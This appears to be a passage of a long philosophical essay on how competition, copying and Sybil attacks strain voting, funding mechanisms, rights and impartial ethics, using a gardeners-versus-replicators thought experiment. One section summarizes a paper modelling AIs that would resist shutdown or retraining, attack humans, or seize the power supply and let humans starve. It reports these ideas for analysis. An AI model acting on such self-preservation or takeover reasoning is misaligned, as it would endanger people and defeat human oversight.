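This is a practical problem for organisations that vote with digital tokens on a blockchain, a shared public record where anybody can open as many accounts ("wallets") as they like. Some of their designers hoped that fees for opening wallets and voting would discourage people from splitting their tokens. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even with fees, the votes an attacker can get grow in proportion to their tokens. If each wallet costs c tokens in fees and holds x tokens, it provides √x votes for x + c tokens. An attacker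 does best by setting x = c, which gives 1/(2√c) votes per token, however many tokens they have. Higher fees reduce this number, but an attacker with twice as many tokens still gets twice as many votes. The paper proves a similar result for every voting rule based only on how much each wallet contains.

Bennett and colleagues then calculated what an attack would have cost under different rules, using 50 past proposals from five such organisations. At Uniswap, a currency exchange, matching all the votes cast would have cost about $303 million on average with one vote per token, and about $75,000 with quadratic voting if the attacker split the tokens between wallets. Under quadratic voting, the same $75,000 in a single wallet would have bought only 0.38% of the votes needed. A visible attack might have brought out more voters, but the difference in cost is about 4,000-fold. Without identity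 checks, quadratic voting would reduce the power of wealthy people who follow the rules and greatly increase the power of those who split their wealth.

Fees that rose steeply with each extra wallet would stop this, but only if somebody knew which wallets belonged to the same person. Some systems try to issue one credential per person, for example by scanning people's eyes. Attackers can still buy other people's credentials if a vote is worth enough to them.

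A related scheme, quadratic funding, pays for projects that benefit many people. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose that a project should receive

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where cᵢ is person i's contribution, and a government or philanthropist pays the difference. A project with one donor who gives $100 receives $100, while a project with a hundred donors who give $1 each receives $10,000. This makes up for the temptation to leave the giving to others. It also makes false names very profitable. Even if the fund paid out only a tenth of what the formula gives, a person who posed as 20 donors of $1 each would pay in $20 and collect $40. The scheme's designers say plainly that it can't work unless it controls fraud, and they consider identity checks clearly necessary.

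Real people can also cheat by working together. Suppose a hundred people each give $1,000 to a worthless project and split the proceeds equally. If the project is paid a tenth of what the formula prescribes, it receives $1 million, so each member gets $10,000 and makes a $9,000 profit. But a member who secretly gives nothing still gets $9,801, which is $801 more than the profit from cooperating. Buterin and colleagues therefore expect such cartels to fall apart unless the members can watch and punish one another.

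This protection depends on the cartel's members having separate interests. A hundred copies of one mind, all devoted to the same cause, would have no reason to cheat each other, so the cartel would hold. Each copy could pass an identity check, and might well be a separate conscious individual, but the formula would count their shared support for the project as that of a hundred independent people.

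### Willingness to pay

VCG and quadratic funding measure value by what people would pay, and people with more money can pay more. If a rich man would pay 10 for a medicine to treat his cat's mild allergy, and a poor woman would pay at most 8 for the same medicine to save her child, VCG gives the medicine to the man and charges him 8. Both reported truthfully what they would pay, and the mechanism worked as designed.

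Buterin and colleagues state that they aim to maximize value in dollars, and they assume that society has already distributed basic resources fairly by some other means. That is a large assumption where competition has gone on for a long time. After 500 periods, the savers in the earlier example are 120 times as rich as the spenders. If each group would give up 1% of its wealth to decide what happens to a forest, the savers outbid the spenders by 120 to 1. Under VCG, past success then gives a group more weight in present decisions, much as it does through bargaining power in Nash's formula.

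Giving everyone an equal budget of credits that they can't buy or sell would remove the advantage of wealth. But each new participant would bring a new budget, so any group that can multiply would have the advantage instead.

### Moral public goods

Mechanisms of this kind might still do a lot to promote values that most people hold weakly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Everyone who wants it benefits whether or not they paid for it, so people tend to pay too little.

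In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values the simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, so without an agreement they all choose simulations. If they agree to use every galaxy for the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as one person could provide. By each person's own standards, this is a thousand times better than acting alone, so the agreement doesn't require anyone to become less selfish.

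The trade has several conditions:

- People must share some values. If everybody's aims are completely different, there is nothing to agree on.
- Power must be spread widely. The number of people has to exceed the ratio between the private and shared values, so in this example a group of 500 would still choose simulations, as would a dictator.
- Something must stop people from leaving the cost to others.
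- People must respond to price. Someone who always gives 5% of their income to good causes will not give more because each dollar now achieves a million times as much.

Spreading power without coordination may even make things worse. A dictator who tires of private luxuries may spend the rest of their fortune on shared goods, while a million people with smaller fortunes may each spend everything on luxuries.

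Forethought finds the condition of sharing the cost without compulsion surprisingly hard to meet. Suppose a contract commits each signer to pay $1, but only if 90% of the population signs. If there are 100 million people and they value the shared good at 0.001% of the private one, success would be worth $900 to each of them. But each person hopes that enough others will sign without them, and in Forethought's model the contract has only a 0.001% chance of going ahead. Requiring every signature would fix this, but then a single refusal would sink the contract. Quadratic funding doesn't help either, because somebody outside the group has to supply the matching money.

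Minds that can edit themselves have another way to avoid paying. One that expects such a contract can stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody offers it the deal and the others are left to fund what it used to want. If everyone does this, the shared value disappears. For these reasons Forethought prefers governments that tax people and spend the money on shared goods that voters choose. It also considers agents who can't communicate but whose decisions are correlated, so that each can treat its own generosity as evidence that the others will be generous. Such agents would have no reason to leave the others to pay, but this conclusion depends on a disputed theory of rational choice.

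The argument is good news for the spenders in the earlier example, since it suggests that even fairly selfish people might devote most of their wealth to something better than private consumption. But it applies to any aim people share, including excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which Forethought mentions as an outcome worse than no agreement. Smaller groups may also do better by trading among themselves. For example, someone who values their nation's good a hundred times as much as the good of all would rather join a billion fellow nationalists than ten billion people from everywhere.

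Replicators don't need the trade because each wants more replicators, whoever makes them, and so already puts all its resources into what they all want. Gardeners who mostly want private gardens have to set up a tax to become as united. A good mechanism could therefore remove one of the replicators' advantages, but it would not give the two groups any goals in common.

### How far identity checks bring persons back

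The designer began with a utilitarian standard that concerned only the total amount of value, yet nearly every mechanism above needs a list of separate participants. Such a list is compatible with impartiality, because an identity check only has to establish that nobody is counted twice, not who anybody is. If two people on the list swap places, along with their wants and their money, the result stays the same, so the procedure still passes the swap test.

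The list also doesn't have to change what the standard values. A hedonist can think that persons matter only as places where pleasure occurs and still need to ask them about it, because they know things the designer doesn't. To that extent, persons return only as sources of information. If the hedonist could measure pleasure directly, the designer would have no reports to check and would not need a list of people to make them.

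Copying makes this harder to maintain, because somebody has to decide what counts as one participant. For humans, counting living bodies usually works well enough. An identity check based on separate minds would catch the rival with two false names, but it wouldn't stop anyone from creating more minds. All 163,840 replicators in generation 14 would pass the check and win the field, just as they did without it.

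A designer who wants to prevent both has to treat some real individuals as less than full units. One way is to give each family line a fixed number of votes. The replicators of generation 14 would share the ten votes of their ancestors, so each would have 1/16,384 of a gardener's say. That seems reasonable if they are unfeeling programs that somebody made to win elections. It is much harder to defend if they can suffer, because equal concern means that an individual's suffering matters just as much however many relatives it has.

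Another way is to admit no new voters after generation 0. The garden would then win every vote by 1,000 to 10. "Everyone alive in generation 0" is a general description, but it picks out the same individuals as a list of their names would. It also leaves the gardeners' own children without a vote.

Mechanism design gives no basis for choosing between these lists, because each mechanism is defined for a given set of participants. It gives no basis for choosing the standard either, since a designer who wanted as much pain as possible could use the revelation principle just as well as a utilitarian could. Someone also has to keep the list, check the names and collect the payments. If the participants choose that person by majority vote in generation 14, the replicators will decide who it is.

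## Constitutional rights as an answer

A constitution could stop a later majority from deciding everything by settling some questions in advance. Suppose the gardeners and replicators agree in generation 0 that nobody may take or destroy a garden that someone else has planted, and that this rule can change only if everyone it protects consents. By generation 14 the replicators have 163,840 of the 164,840 votes. They can use those votes to set taxes, appoint officials and decide what happens to the open field, but not to clear a garden that someone else has planted.

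Constitutional rights protect each holder by a general rule that neither majorities nor powerful individuals may override. Examples include bans on torture and guarantees of free speech. These rights limit what people may do in pursuit of a standard of better and worse, but they don't provide a full standard themselves.

### Rights that name nobody

The rule "nobody may torture a person" mentions no individual. It would protect Ann and Ben exactly as before if they swapped places, so it passes the swap test. Yet it is still about persons. Written out in full, the rule is that for every x, if x is a person, then nobody may torture x. The letter x stands for each person in turn rather than naming one, and if there were no persons, it would have nothing to stand for.

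"Less pain is better" also passes the test, but under that standard persons matter only as places where pain occurs. So not every standard that names nobody treats persons as separate individuals, though the rule about torture does.

Competition can change the verdict of a total, because each additional individual adds an entry. A rule that begins "for every x" applies equally to each individual, however many there are. If the replicators double in number, twice as many of them have a right not to be tortured, but the gardeners' right is as strong as before. Competition still influences who exists, as the third premise of the original argument claims, but it doesn't determine whether a gardener may be tortured.

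Constitutional rights work best when people can respect them by leaving the holder alone. Honouring a right to food or electricity uses up resources, and could become impossible with enough new holders. A right also covers only what it mentions, so the rule about planted gardens doesn't protect the open field.

### Agreeing on rules under uncertainty

*The Calculus of Consent*, which the economist James Buchanan wrote with Gordon Tullock in 1962, gives people who expect to be in the majority a selfish reason to accept such limits. It separates the choice of rules from the decisions people later make under those rules. Someone voting on a particular tax usually knows whether she would have to pay it, but when she chooses a voting rule that will last for decades, she can't foresee which side she will be on in every dispute. *Constitutional Uncertainties* explains that she would want a high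 threshold of agreement for proposals she dislikes and a low one for those she likes, so she has to weigh one against the other.

Suppose every proposal gives each supporter 1 unit and takes 3 from each opponent. If 60% of people support a proposal, a simple majority will pass it, although the average person loses 0.6 units. When a share s of the population is in favour, the average gain is s − 3(1 − s), which is positive only if s is above 75%. People who were equally likely to end up anywhere in the population would therefore all prefer a three-quarters rule to a simple majority. If opponents stood to lose 99 units each, the threshold would be 99%, which comes close to giving each person a right. Buchanan and Tullock weigh the benefit of a higher threshold against the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which grow as more people become able to block a decision.

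This argument assumes that people are really uncertain about where they will stand, whereas behind Rawls's veil of ignorance they disregard what they know. So the argument fails when people can predict their position. The ten replicators of generation 0 can work out that they will be in the majority from generation 7 onwards, so they have good reason to want minority protections that expire at that point.

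### Rights that start from anarchy

*The Limits of Liberty* (Buchanan 1975) considers people who know they are unequal. Buchanan pointed out that the earlier book had made everyone equal in one respect, since nobody could foresee how the rules would affect them, and he dropped that assumption.

Buchanan starts with people who have no law. Each divides their effort between producing goods, guarding them and stealing from others, until nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. He calls the result the natural distribution. Guarding and stealing produce nothing, so everyone can gain from a "disarmament" contract in which they all agree to do less of both. In one of his examples, A gets 9 units of utility and B gets 2 in anarchy, but they get 19 and 7 if each respects the other's rights.

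Some agreements need more than a promise to stop stealing. If B lives better by robbing A than by farming poor land, A will have to hand over some goods before B has any reason to respect A's property. So the contract can include redistribution, but only to people who are good enough at stealing. If B is too weak to steal or resist, the result may be a slave contract, in which B works for A and keeps a little more than bare subsistence. Buchanan includes this case to make his theory general, but he doesn't recommend it.

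Rights also change when power does. In another of his examples, A would get 10 units in anarchy and B would get 2. The contract gives them 15 and 7, which is also the division Nash's formula would produce. Years later, A comes to think that each of them would get 6 in anarchy. A's 15 units now look insecure, so A may accept a new division of 13 and 9. Nash's formula would now give them 11 each. In this theory, constitutional rights move in the same direction as bargaining power, though they may lag behind it.

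If rights depend on agreement, the stronger party can shape them both when people first agree on them and whenever they renegotiate. For example, the gardeners might be strong enough in generation 0 to obtain a ban on replication, but by generation 14 the replicators might be strong enough to renegotiate and obtain the gardens.

Buchanan could reply that he is mainly explaining how law might emerge among unequal people, and as an explanation the theory is plausible. He thinks the case for freedom is stronger if it doesn't assume that people are equal. He also protects the weaker party by insisting that basic rights may change only by agreement. He argues that anyone who wants to impose a change has to explain who would have the right to impose it.

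But requiring unanimous consent protects whatever distribution already exists, including one that began in conquest. Buchanan accepts this and says people must evaluate the status quo as if it were a legitimate contract, regardless of its history. Slaves would then need their owners' agreement to become free. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, Parliament granted the owners £20 million in compensation and the slaves nothing, which is roughly what one would expect from such an agreement.

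### Rawls's liberties and Nozick's constraints

Rawls and Nozick both held that individuals have rights that the general welfare can't override, and neither based those rights on what people could get under anarchy. They disagreed about which rights these are.

Rawls holds that, at least in reasonably favourable conditions, a society may restrict a basic liberty only to protect the basic liberties themselves, not to become richer. These liberties include freedom of conscience and speech, the vote, protection from arbitrary arrest, and the right to hold personal property, but not the right to own factories or an unlimited freedom of contract. A person with nothing to sell therefore has the same basic liberties as everyone else, and the state may tax large fortunes to benefit the worst-off.

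Nozick described rights as side constraints, limits on what each person may do whatever their goals. He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would aim to minimise the total number of violations. Suppose a mob will kill five innocent replicators unless a judge has one innocent gardener executed. A judge who wanted to minimise violations would order the execution, even though a side constraint against killing innocent people would forbid it.

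When some holders of rights can multiply, adding up violations makes the verdict depend on numbers again, because the most numerous group will usually have the most violations to prevent. Side constraints avoid this because they don't require adding up violations. But they are agent-relative, since they forbid the judge to kill anyone himself even if more killings follow. Anyone who wants a standard that is both impartial and agent-neutral therefore can't accept them in this form.

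Nozick's rights also include strong property rights. People own what they acquire without wronging anyone, or receive from its owner by gift or trade. He added a limit, adapted from Locke, so that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they like. The open field could go to whoever claimed it first, provided this left nobody worse off. Apart from this limit, the size of a fortune doesn't affect the owner's right to it. After 500 periods the savers in the earlier example own more than 99% of all wealth. Nozick's constraints protect the weak from assault, but they would also forbid taxing any of that wealth to feed an abandoned baby.

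### What rights can cost

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that even very modest rights can conflict with what everybody wants. His example involves a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than expose the lewd man to it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but would get more enjoyment from the thought of the prude having to read it.

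| Outcome | Prude's ranking | Lewd man's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| The lewd man reads it | 3rd | 2nd |
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book. Then "nobody" must rank above "the prude", because the prude prefers it and the choice is his. Likewise, the lewd man's right puts "the lewd man" above "nobody". But both men prefer "the prude" to "the lewd man", so each of the three outcomes ranks below another. Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can handle every set of preferences if it always respects unanimous preferences and also gives at least two people the final say over one private choice each.

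If both men exercise their rights, the lewd man reads the book, though both would rather the prude did. If each man's favourite outcome is worth 3 points, his second 2 and his last none, the lewd man reading the book scores 2 in total, compared with 3 if nobody reads it and 5 if the prude does.

The men could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd man doesn't. Sen replied that somebody would then have to check what they read in private, which would do little for liberty. Nozick answered that rights remove some choices from society's control rather than ranking outcomes, and society then ranks the options that are left. This removes the contradiction, but everyone may still prefer an outcome that nobody has the right to impose.

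Another response is to ignore preferences about other people's private lives. That works well for the prude, who has plenty of other wishes. But it would be hard on the replicators, who want only for more replicators to exist.

By utilitarian standards, the loss from respecting a right can be far larger than in Sen's example. In the colony described earlier, 10,240 copies with a well-being of 15 would raise total well-being by 123,600 after subtracting the settlers' losses. If each settler has a right to enough electricity to stay at 50, the colony must forgo this gain. A utilitarian may support such a right as a rule that usually works out best, but will want to suspend it when doing so would bring a large and certain gain.

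### Limits on reproduction and votes for copies

Even with their gardens safe, the gardeners would lose every vote on anything their rights didn't cover. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds.

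If the fund stayed the same size, a basic income would also shrink, from 100 units each in generation 0 to 0.6 in generation 14. Bostrom and Shulman say that a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction anyway, but that digital minds would make them necessary in the short run rather than the very long run. They also want limits to protect the minds themselves, since a company that makes copies for profit may lack the sympathy that a parent has for a child.

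A rule that each individual may create only one successor, to take over when it dies, mentions no particular individual and passes the swap test. But it would not burden the gardeners, who keep their numbers constant anyway, while it would deny the replicators the only thing they want. Equal concern requires taking some account of that difference, so a fair limit might allow slow growth. Any limit would also need strict enforcement, because a single replicator that escaped it and kept doubling would have 1,024 descendants after ten generations.

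Bostrom and Shulman propose that a mind's moral status shouldn't depend on what it is made of or how it came to exist. But they allow that copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin. This seems unfair to the copies, who didn't choose to be made. Punishing the maker instead may not deter them, though. As the same paper points out, minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a group's goal don't fear personal punishment, so sanctions may have to target the goal. Taking away the extra votes does this by removing the reason for making the copies.

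Dearnaley and Herd's *After Alignment* discusses a simpler limit. Roger Dearnaley proposes one vote per original human body. People who upload their minds to computers and copy themselves would have to share one vote among the copies. Adding a voter would then require making another human being, which takes a lot of time and money.

Seth Herd objects that two copies who have lived apart for a thousand years are clearly different people. Dearnaley answers that anyone who dislikes splitting their vote can choose not to make copies. This is a fair reply to the person who decides to copy herself, but less so to the copies a thousand years later. The proposal also divides "ethical weight" the same way it divides votes, which is harder to accept. A society can give two copies half a vote each without holding that torturing both is only as bad as torturing one.

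Herd also objects that whoever has the most children will control the future even if only biological humans can vote. Dearnaley replies that children often disagree with their parents. If a movement's couples have four children each but half of the children leave, the movement doesn't grow. The makers of digital minds, however, can ensure that those minds agree with them. Dearnaley concedes that the proposal is a "bandaid" and that cheap cloning followed by mass uploading would defeat it.

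### Contract and property rights for AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) recommends a different kind of right, for a different reason. It considers AI systems that are at least as capable as humans and have goals that conflict with human goals. At present, such a system would be the property of a company that would want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would want to prevent this.

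In their model, humans and AIs get 3,000 units each if they leave each other alone, and 1,000 each if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

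A right not to be deleted might help, but only under favourable conditions. Humans could then make the AI work for them and divide the 5,000 units so that they get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500. The AI would accept, since it would get only 1,000 by fighting. But if a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 units instead of 5,000, no division would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer this to leaving the AI alone, a total of more than 4,000. The AI also has little reason to trust humans to keep honouring a right when doing so brings them only losses.

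Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. For example, an AI could supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Courts can enforce ordinary trades like this, but not a promise between humans and AIs never to destroy each other, because no victim would be left to bring a lawsuit after a breach. Billions of trades over many years could make peace worth more to both sides than victory.

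Such trade could continue even if AIs became better than humans at everything. Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying Betty $300 to do them, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers so it can use the chips for something more valuable.

However, this depends on what the AI is short of. If it is energy, which humans also need to stay alive, the AI may do better by taking over the power supply and letting them starve. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and agree that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to trade. But they argue that it would have to be very powerful, because war destroys resources. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect only 40% from fighting,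 so both should accept an equal split. But if the AI had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2%, it could expect about 93%. Without gains from trade, humans would then have to settle for less than 7% to offer it a better deal.

Property and contract therefore mostly protect those who own or produce something that others want. Gauthier's theory had the same problem with beings who have nothing to offer, and here the humans may be those beings. Other rights don't depend on having anything to trade, but some lose their value as the population grows.

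| Right | Value to someone with nothing to trade | What rapid copying by others does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to be killed or tortured | High | Nothing, if somebody enforces it |
| Equal share of public income | High | Shrinks each share |
| Equal vote | Depends on having allies | Makes each vote count for less |
| Property and contract | Low | Leaves existing property intact, but may lower wages |

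Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to reproduce or to improve their own abilities, since either could quickly upset the balance of power. They leave open whether AIs should be able to vote. Many countries enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who can't vote, and few tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trade. Non-voters therefore have some protection as long as they remain useful.

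### Who decides who holds rights

A right for "every person" protects nobody until someone decides who counts as a person, and if the winners of competition decide, they can exclude the losers. Dearnaley's series of posts *AI, Alignment, and Ethics* argues that using an ethical system to decide who counts is circular, because each system supports its own answer. The series turns to evolution and human psychology instead. Dearnaley would give rights to evolved beings of human-level intelligence, including animals whose intelligence people had raised to that level.

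But this makes membership depend on past competition, and as Huxley argued, explaining a moral feeling doesn't justify it. The circularity is also less serious than it looks, because every theory has to start from some moral judgement, and "whoever can suffer has a right not to be tortured" is a better starting point than most.

Dearnaley's other way to keep the list short is to build highly intelligent AIs that care only about human interests and would decline rights if offered them. Bostrom and Shulman are more cautious, and warn that a mind's consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered the mind to give it.

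A society doesn't have to give every right to the same beings. It loses very little if it mistakenly gives an unfeeling program a right not to be tortured, but it may lose control of its government if it gives votes to a million such programs. So there is a good case for protecting every being that might be able to suffer, while being much stricter about who can vote. Voters may then neglect those who can't vote, as they often neglect animals now, so the wider protections need to be hard to repeal.

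Copying raises a further difficulty, because rights written for humans assume clear boundaries between persons. The post *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's list seems "too anthropomorphic", as if they were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to a world that its basic categories don't fit. For example, if someone deletes a program that has a backup from an hour ago, it is unclear whether they have killed a person or given one amnesia. A constitution could avoid part of the problem by forbidding specific harms, such as causing severe pain, instead of relying on a count of persons.

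### Rights without an enforcer

A right that nobody enforces gives little protection. In Buchanan's example, A gets 19 units when both sides respect each other's rights, but 22 by cheating while B keeps the agreement. Two people can deter each other by threatening to retaliate, but in a large society one more thief doesn't noticeably change how everyone else behaves, so people need an enforcer. Buchanan compares the state to a referee whom two boys appoint only to apply the rules they have chosen for a game of marbles. But people may be unable to control a state strong enough to enforce their rights, and Buchanan finds no obvious way to constrain it.

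The enforcer may also lose interest in protecting the weak. Buchanan expects it to become less willing to defend an old distribution as that distribution moves further from what people would now get in anarchy. For example, by generation 14 a police force made up of replicators might be slow to answer calls from gardeners.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI could make enforcement far more stable. Exact copies of a mind committed to minority rights could guard a constitution indefinitely. Rivals who distrust each other might let the less skilled side design the enforcer and the more skilled side inspect it, which makes it harder for the more skilled side to hide a flaw. This fails if the less skilled side can't design a good enough enforcer. The same technology could also make a tyranny permanent, so whoever controls the first enforcers would have enormous power.

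Law can have some influence even on parties strong enough to ignore it. If each side gains from peace as long as the other also keeps it, each needs to know what the other intends. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting rights can signal those intentions and help both sides settle on cooperation. But a signal can't help much once one side would rather fight no matter what the other does.

If the replicators clear the gardens in generation 14, the constitution collapses in practice, but the replicators still violate the gardeners' rights. It is harder to argue that they have violated rights under Buchanan's theory, because the new balance of power could become the starting point for the next agreement.

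### Competition between constitutions

Constitutions are subject to competition. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that groups adopted most of their rules of property, contract and honesty by habit or accident rather than by design, often without understanding what the rules did. In his account, groups with useful rules then grew in wealth and numbers, and other people joined them, copied them or lost ground to them. If this is correct, the rights that survive will tend to be those that help a society grow.

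Hayek's theory explains the success of property and contract better than it explains the protection of people who can't work. It is also hard to test, because societies with similar rules have had very different histories. Hayek himself denied that whatever survives is good, remarking in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988) that cockroaches have survived for a long time too. Buchanan likewise wrote that the institutions that survive and prosper "need not be those which are 'best'", as judged by the people who live under them.

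The threat depends on how much each right slows growth. Suppose one society grows by 5% each period, and another grows by 4.9% because it cares for people who can't contribute. After 500 periods, the first will be only 1.6 times as rich as the second, whereas the savers ended up 120 times as rich as the spenders. Some rights may even pay for themselves, since people who feel secure have more reason to invest and less reason to rebel.

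Limits on reproduction put a country at a much greater disadvantage. If one country holds its replicators at ten while its neighbour starts with ten and lets them double each generation, the neighbour will have more than 16,000 times as many by generation 14. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would override the values of existing governments and electorates in favour of "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run". To keep such a limit, a country would need one of Assadi's three stops: a world government, an enforceable agreement with its neighbours, or defences strong enough to hold them off.

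## Giving up strict impartiality

The gardeners lose the open field in generation 7 because every individual's preference counts equally, however recently that individual arrived. They could reject this rule and give more weight to people who already exist, or to their own community, than to everyone else. The replicators' growth would then affect the verdict much less. But the gardeners would have to explain why their own side deserves the extra weight, and the replicators could give the same explanation for favoring theirs.

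### What is bad must be bad for someone

The mildest departure from strict impartiality is a person-affecting view, which Parfit states as "what is bad must be bad for someone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives a cautious version, on which a choice makes a future worse only if it is bad for at least one person who does or will exist in that future. So on this view, a future can't be worse merely because some happy people are missing from it. Narveson's slogan, which gave the settlers grounds to refuse the company's copies, expresses the same idea.

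The main difficulty is the nonidentity problem. If your parents had conceived a child a moment earlier or later, a different sperm would probably have reached the egg, and somebody else would have been born. Any large policy changes who has children with whom and when, so it eventually changes who exists. Parfit imagined a community that uses up its natural resources, so that people live slightly better for two centuries and much worse after that. The later people would almost certainly never have existed if the community had conserved its resources, so if their lives are still worth living, the policy isn't worse for any of them.

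The same reasoning applies to competition. Suppose a society could restrain competition but doesn't, and centuries later everyone does the drab labour of Bostrom's scenario and has a life just worth living. Restraint would have produced different people, so none of these workers would have been better off under it. A person-affecting view removes the moral reward for creating happy copies, but it also makes it hard to explain what is wrong with the dreary world that competition has produced.

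Some philosophers accept that such choices aren't wrong. Others argue that a choice can harm people without leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, which would give the workers grounds for complaint.

A third group combines person-affecting values with impersonal ones, so that happy new lives count for something. One way is to count new lives at a fixed discount, but a population that keeps doubling soon overcomes it. The settlers lose 30,000 units of well-being in total, while 10,240 copies at 15 units each would have 153,600. The settlers' loss outweighs the copies' well-being only if new lives count for less than about a fifth of their full weight. After ten more doublings, if the settlers' loss stayed the same, the copies would outweigh it even at one five-thousandth of full weight.

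### Williams on taking the human side

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended a more openly partial view in *The Human Prejudice*. He thought people may give special consideration to human beings simply because they are human. He found it unsurprising that humans are more important "to us", but he didn't claim that they matter more to the universe, since he thought the universe had no point of view from which anything could matter.

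Critics such as Peter Singer call this attitude speciesism and compare it to racism. Williams replied that when racists had to defend themselves, they relied on further, false claims, for instance about intelligence, that served to support the racist system. "She's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such claims. When people hear that someone is trapped in a burning building, they send help without asking about the person's mental abilities. Singer would instead assess each individual for properties such as self-awareness. Williams asked why those properties should be relevant if being human is not.

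Williams also criticised the imaginary impartial observer that many utilitarians use to correct for bias. He argued that anyone who really took on all the world's suffering would find it unendurable and would destroy the planet if they could. This objection applies to an observer who registers only suffering, the simple case he chose. An observer who also took on every creature's pleasures might want the planet to continue.

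*A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against several complaints from the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that Williams underestimated how similar speciesism is to racism and ignored how arbitrary species membership is. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, adds that critics of human privilege don't need a cosmic point of view either, since someone can judge as a human being that humans are not more important than other animals.

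That last objection seems right. Even if there is no view from the universe, people still have to decide how much to favour their own kind, and "they matter more to us" doesn't settle how much they ought to matter. A racist could say the same about their own race. Williams's best answer is that other human groups can speak for themselves and demand a justification, while animals can't. But that answer doesn't justify favouring the gardeners over the replicators if the replicators can argue just as well.

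Williams saw that rational outsiders would raise a new kind of question. He imagined benevolent aliens, better than humans at running peaceful societies, who want to remove human prejudices and some human cultures with them. Some people would collaborate on principle, and others would resist in the name of humanity. If the aliens decided that the region would never improve until humans were gone, those collaborating on principle might have to agree. Williams thought the only question left at that point would be "Which side are you on?"

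Group loyalty gives a gardener a reason to resist even a wise and numerous opponent, so her judgment doesn't depend on who wins. It gives a replicator just as much reason to take the other side. Williams himself warned of the lies and violence that often go with such loyalty. Loyalty to humanity also offers no protection in a contest between humans, such as the savers and the spenders.

### Eigenism

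Williams gave no measure of how much more one's own side should count. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a formula for it. The name comes from the German prefix *eigen*, meaning "own". Each agent has a pattern u, made up of such things as its memories, values and relationships, and it should maximise

Sᵤ = Σ cᵤ(i) × w(i), summed over every individual i,

where w(i) is the well-being of i and cᵤ(i) is i's connectedness, the degree to which i carries the agent's pattern. The formula leaves open what well-being is.

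An egoist gives itself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives every sentient being 1. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie between these extremes, so a parent may save their own child from a fire instead of two strangers. Likewise, a mayor should not sell the city's parks to feed a utility monster, because the monster has no part in the city's shared life.

To measure connectedness, Hendrycks divides a pattern into pieces of information, or "tiles". Counting shared tiles isn't enough, because millions of people share the commonest ones. He therefore borrows a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the credit for a joint result, in which each contributor gets credit for what it adds to the others' contributions. If the tiles are independent of one another, this means splitting the credit for each tile equally among everyone who carries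 it:

cᵤ(i) = (1/H(u)) × Σ H(X)/n(X), summed over the tiles X that i shares with u.

Here H(X) is the amount of information in a tile, n(X) is the number of individuals who carry it, and H(u) is the amount in the whole pattern.

Suppose a woman's pattern contains 10 units of information. Six are private memories, two are memories that only she and her husband have, and two are things that all 1,000 people in her town know. Her connectedness is (6 + 1 + 0.002)/10, or about 0.70. Her husband's is about 0.10, and each neighbour's is 0.0002. The values for everyone in the town add up to 1.

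Because the shares add up to 1 in this version, the utilitarian extreme becomes the average view rather than the total view. Equal shares among N individuals are 1/N each, which is the weight Hendrycks gives utilitarians when he compares the theories numerically, and adding up well-being with those weights gives the average.

### How newcomers dilute the total

Hendrycks uses the splitting of credit to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Take a community of N flourishing members, each with well-being w_high, and add M strangers whose lives are barely worth living, at w_low. The value of the result depends on the community's own pattern u:

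1. The strangers have no history with the community, so they share only generic information with it, such as a common language. Call the amount I.
2. The members carry this information too, so N + M individuals now split the credit. Each stranger's connectedness is about I/((N + M) × H(u)).
3. Together the strangers contribute M/(N + M) × I/H(u) × w_low. However large M becomes, this can't exceed I/H(u) × w_low.
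4. The credit they gain is credit the members lose. The total therefore changes by M/(N + M) × I/H(u) × (w_low − w_high), which is negative because w_low is smaller than w_high.

For example, suppose the 1,000 settlers each have a well-being of 50, newcomers each have 5, a fifth of the settlers' pattern is generic, and the newcomers do the settlers no harm.

| Newcomers | Newcomers' contribution | Community's total |
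|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 45.5 |
| 10,240 | 0.91 | 41.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 41.0 |

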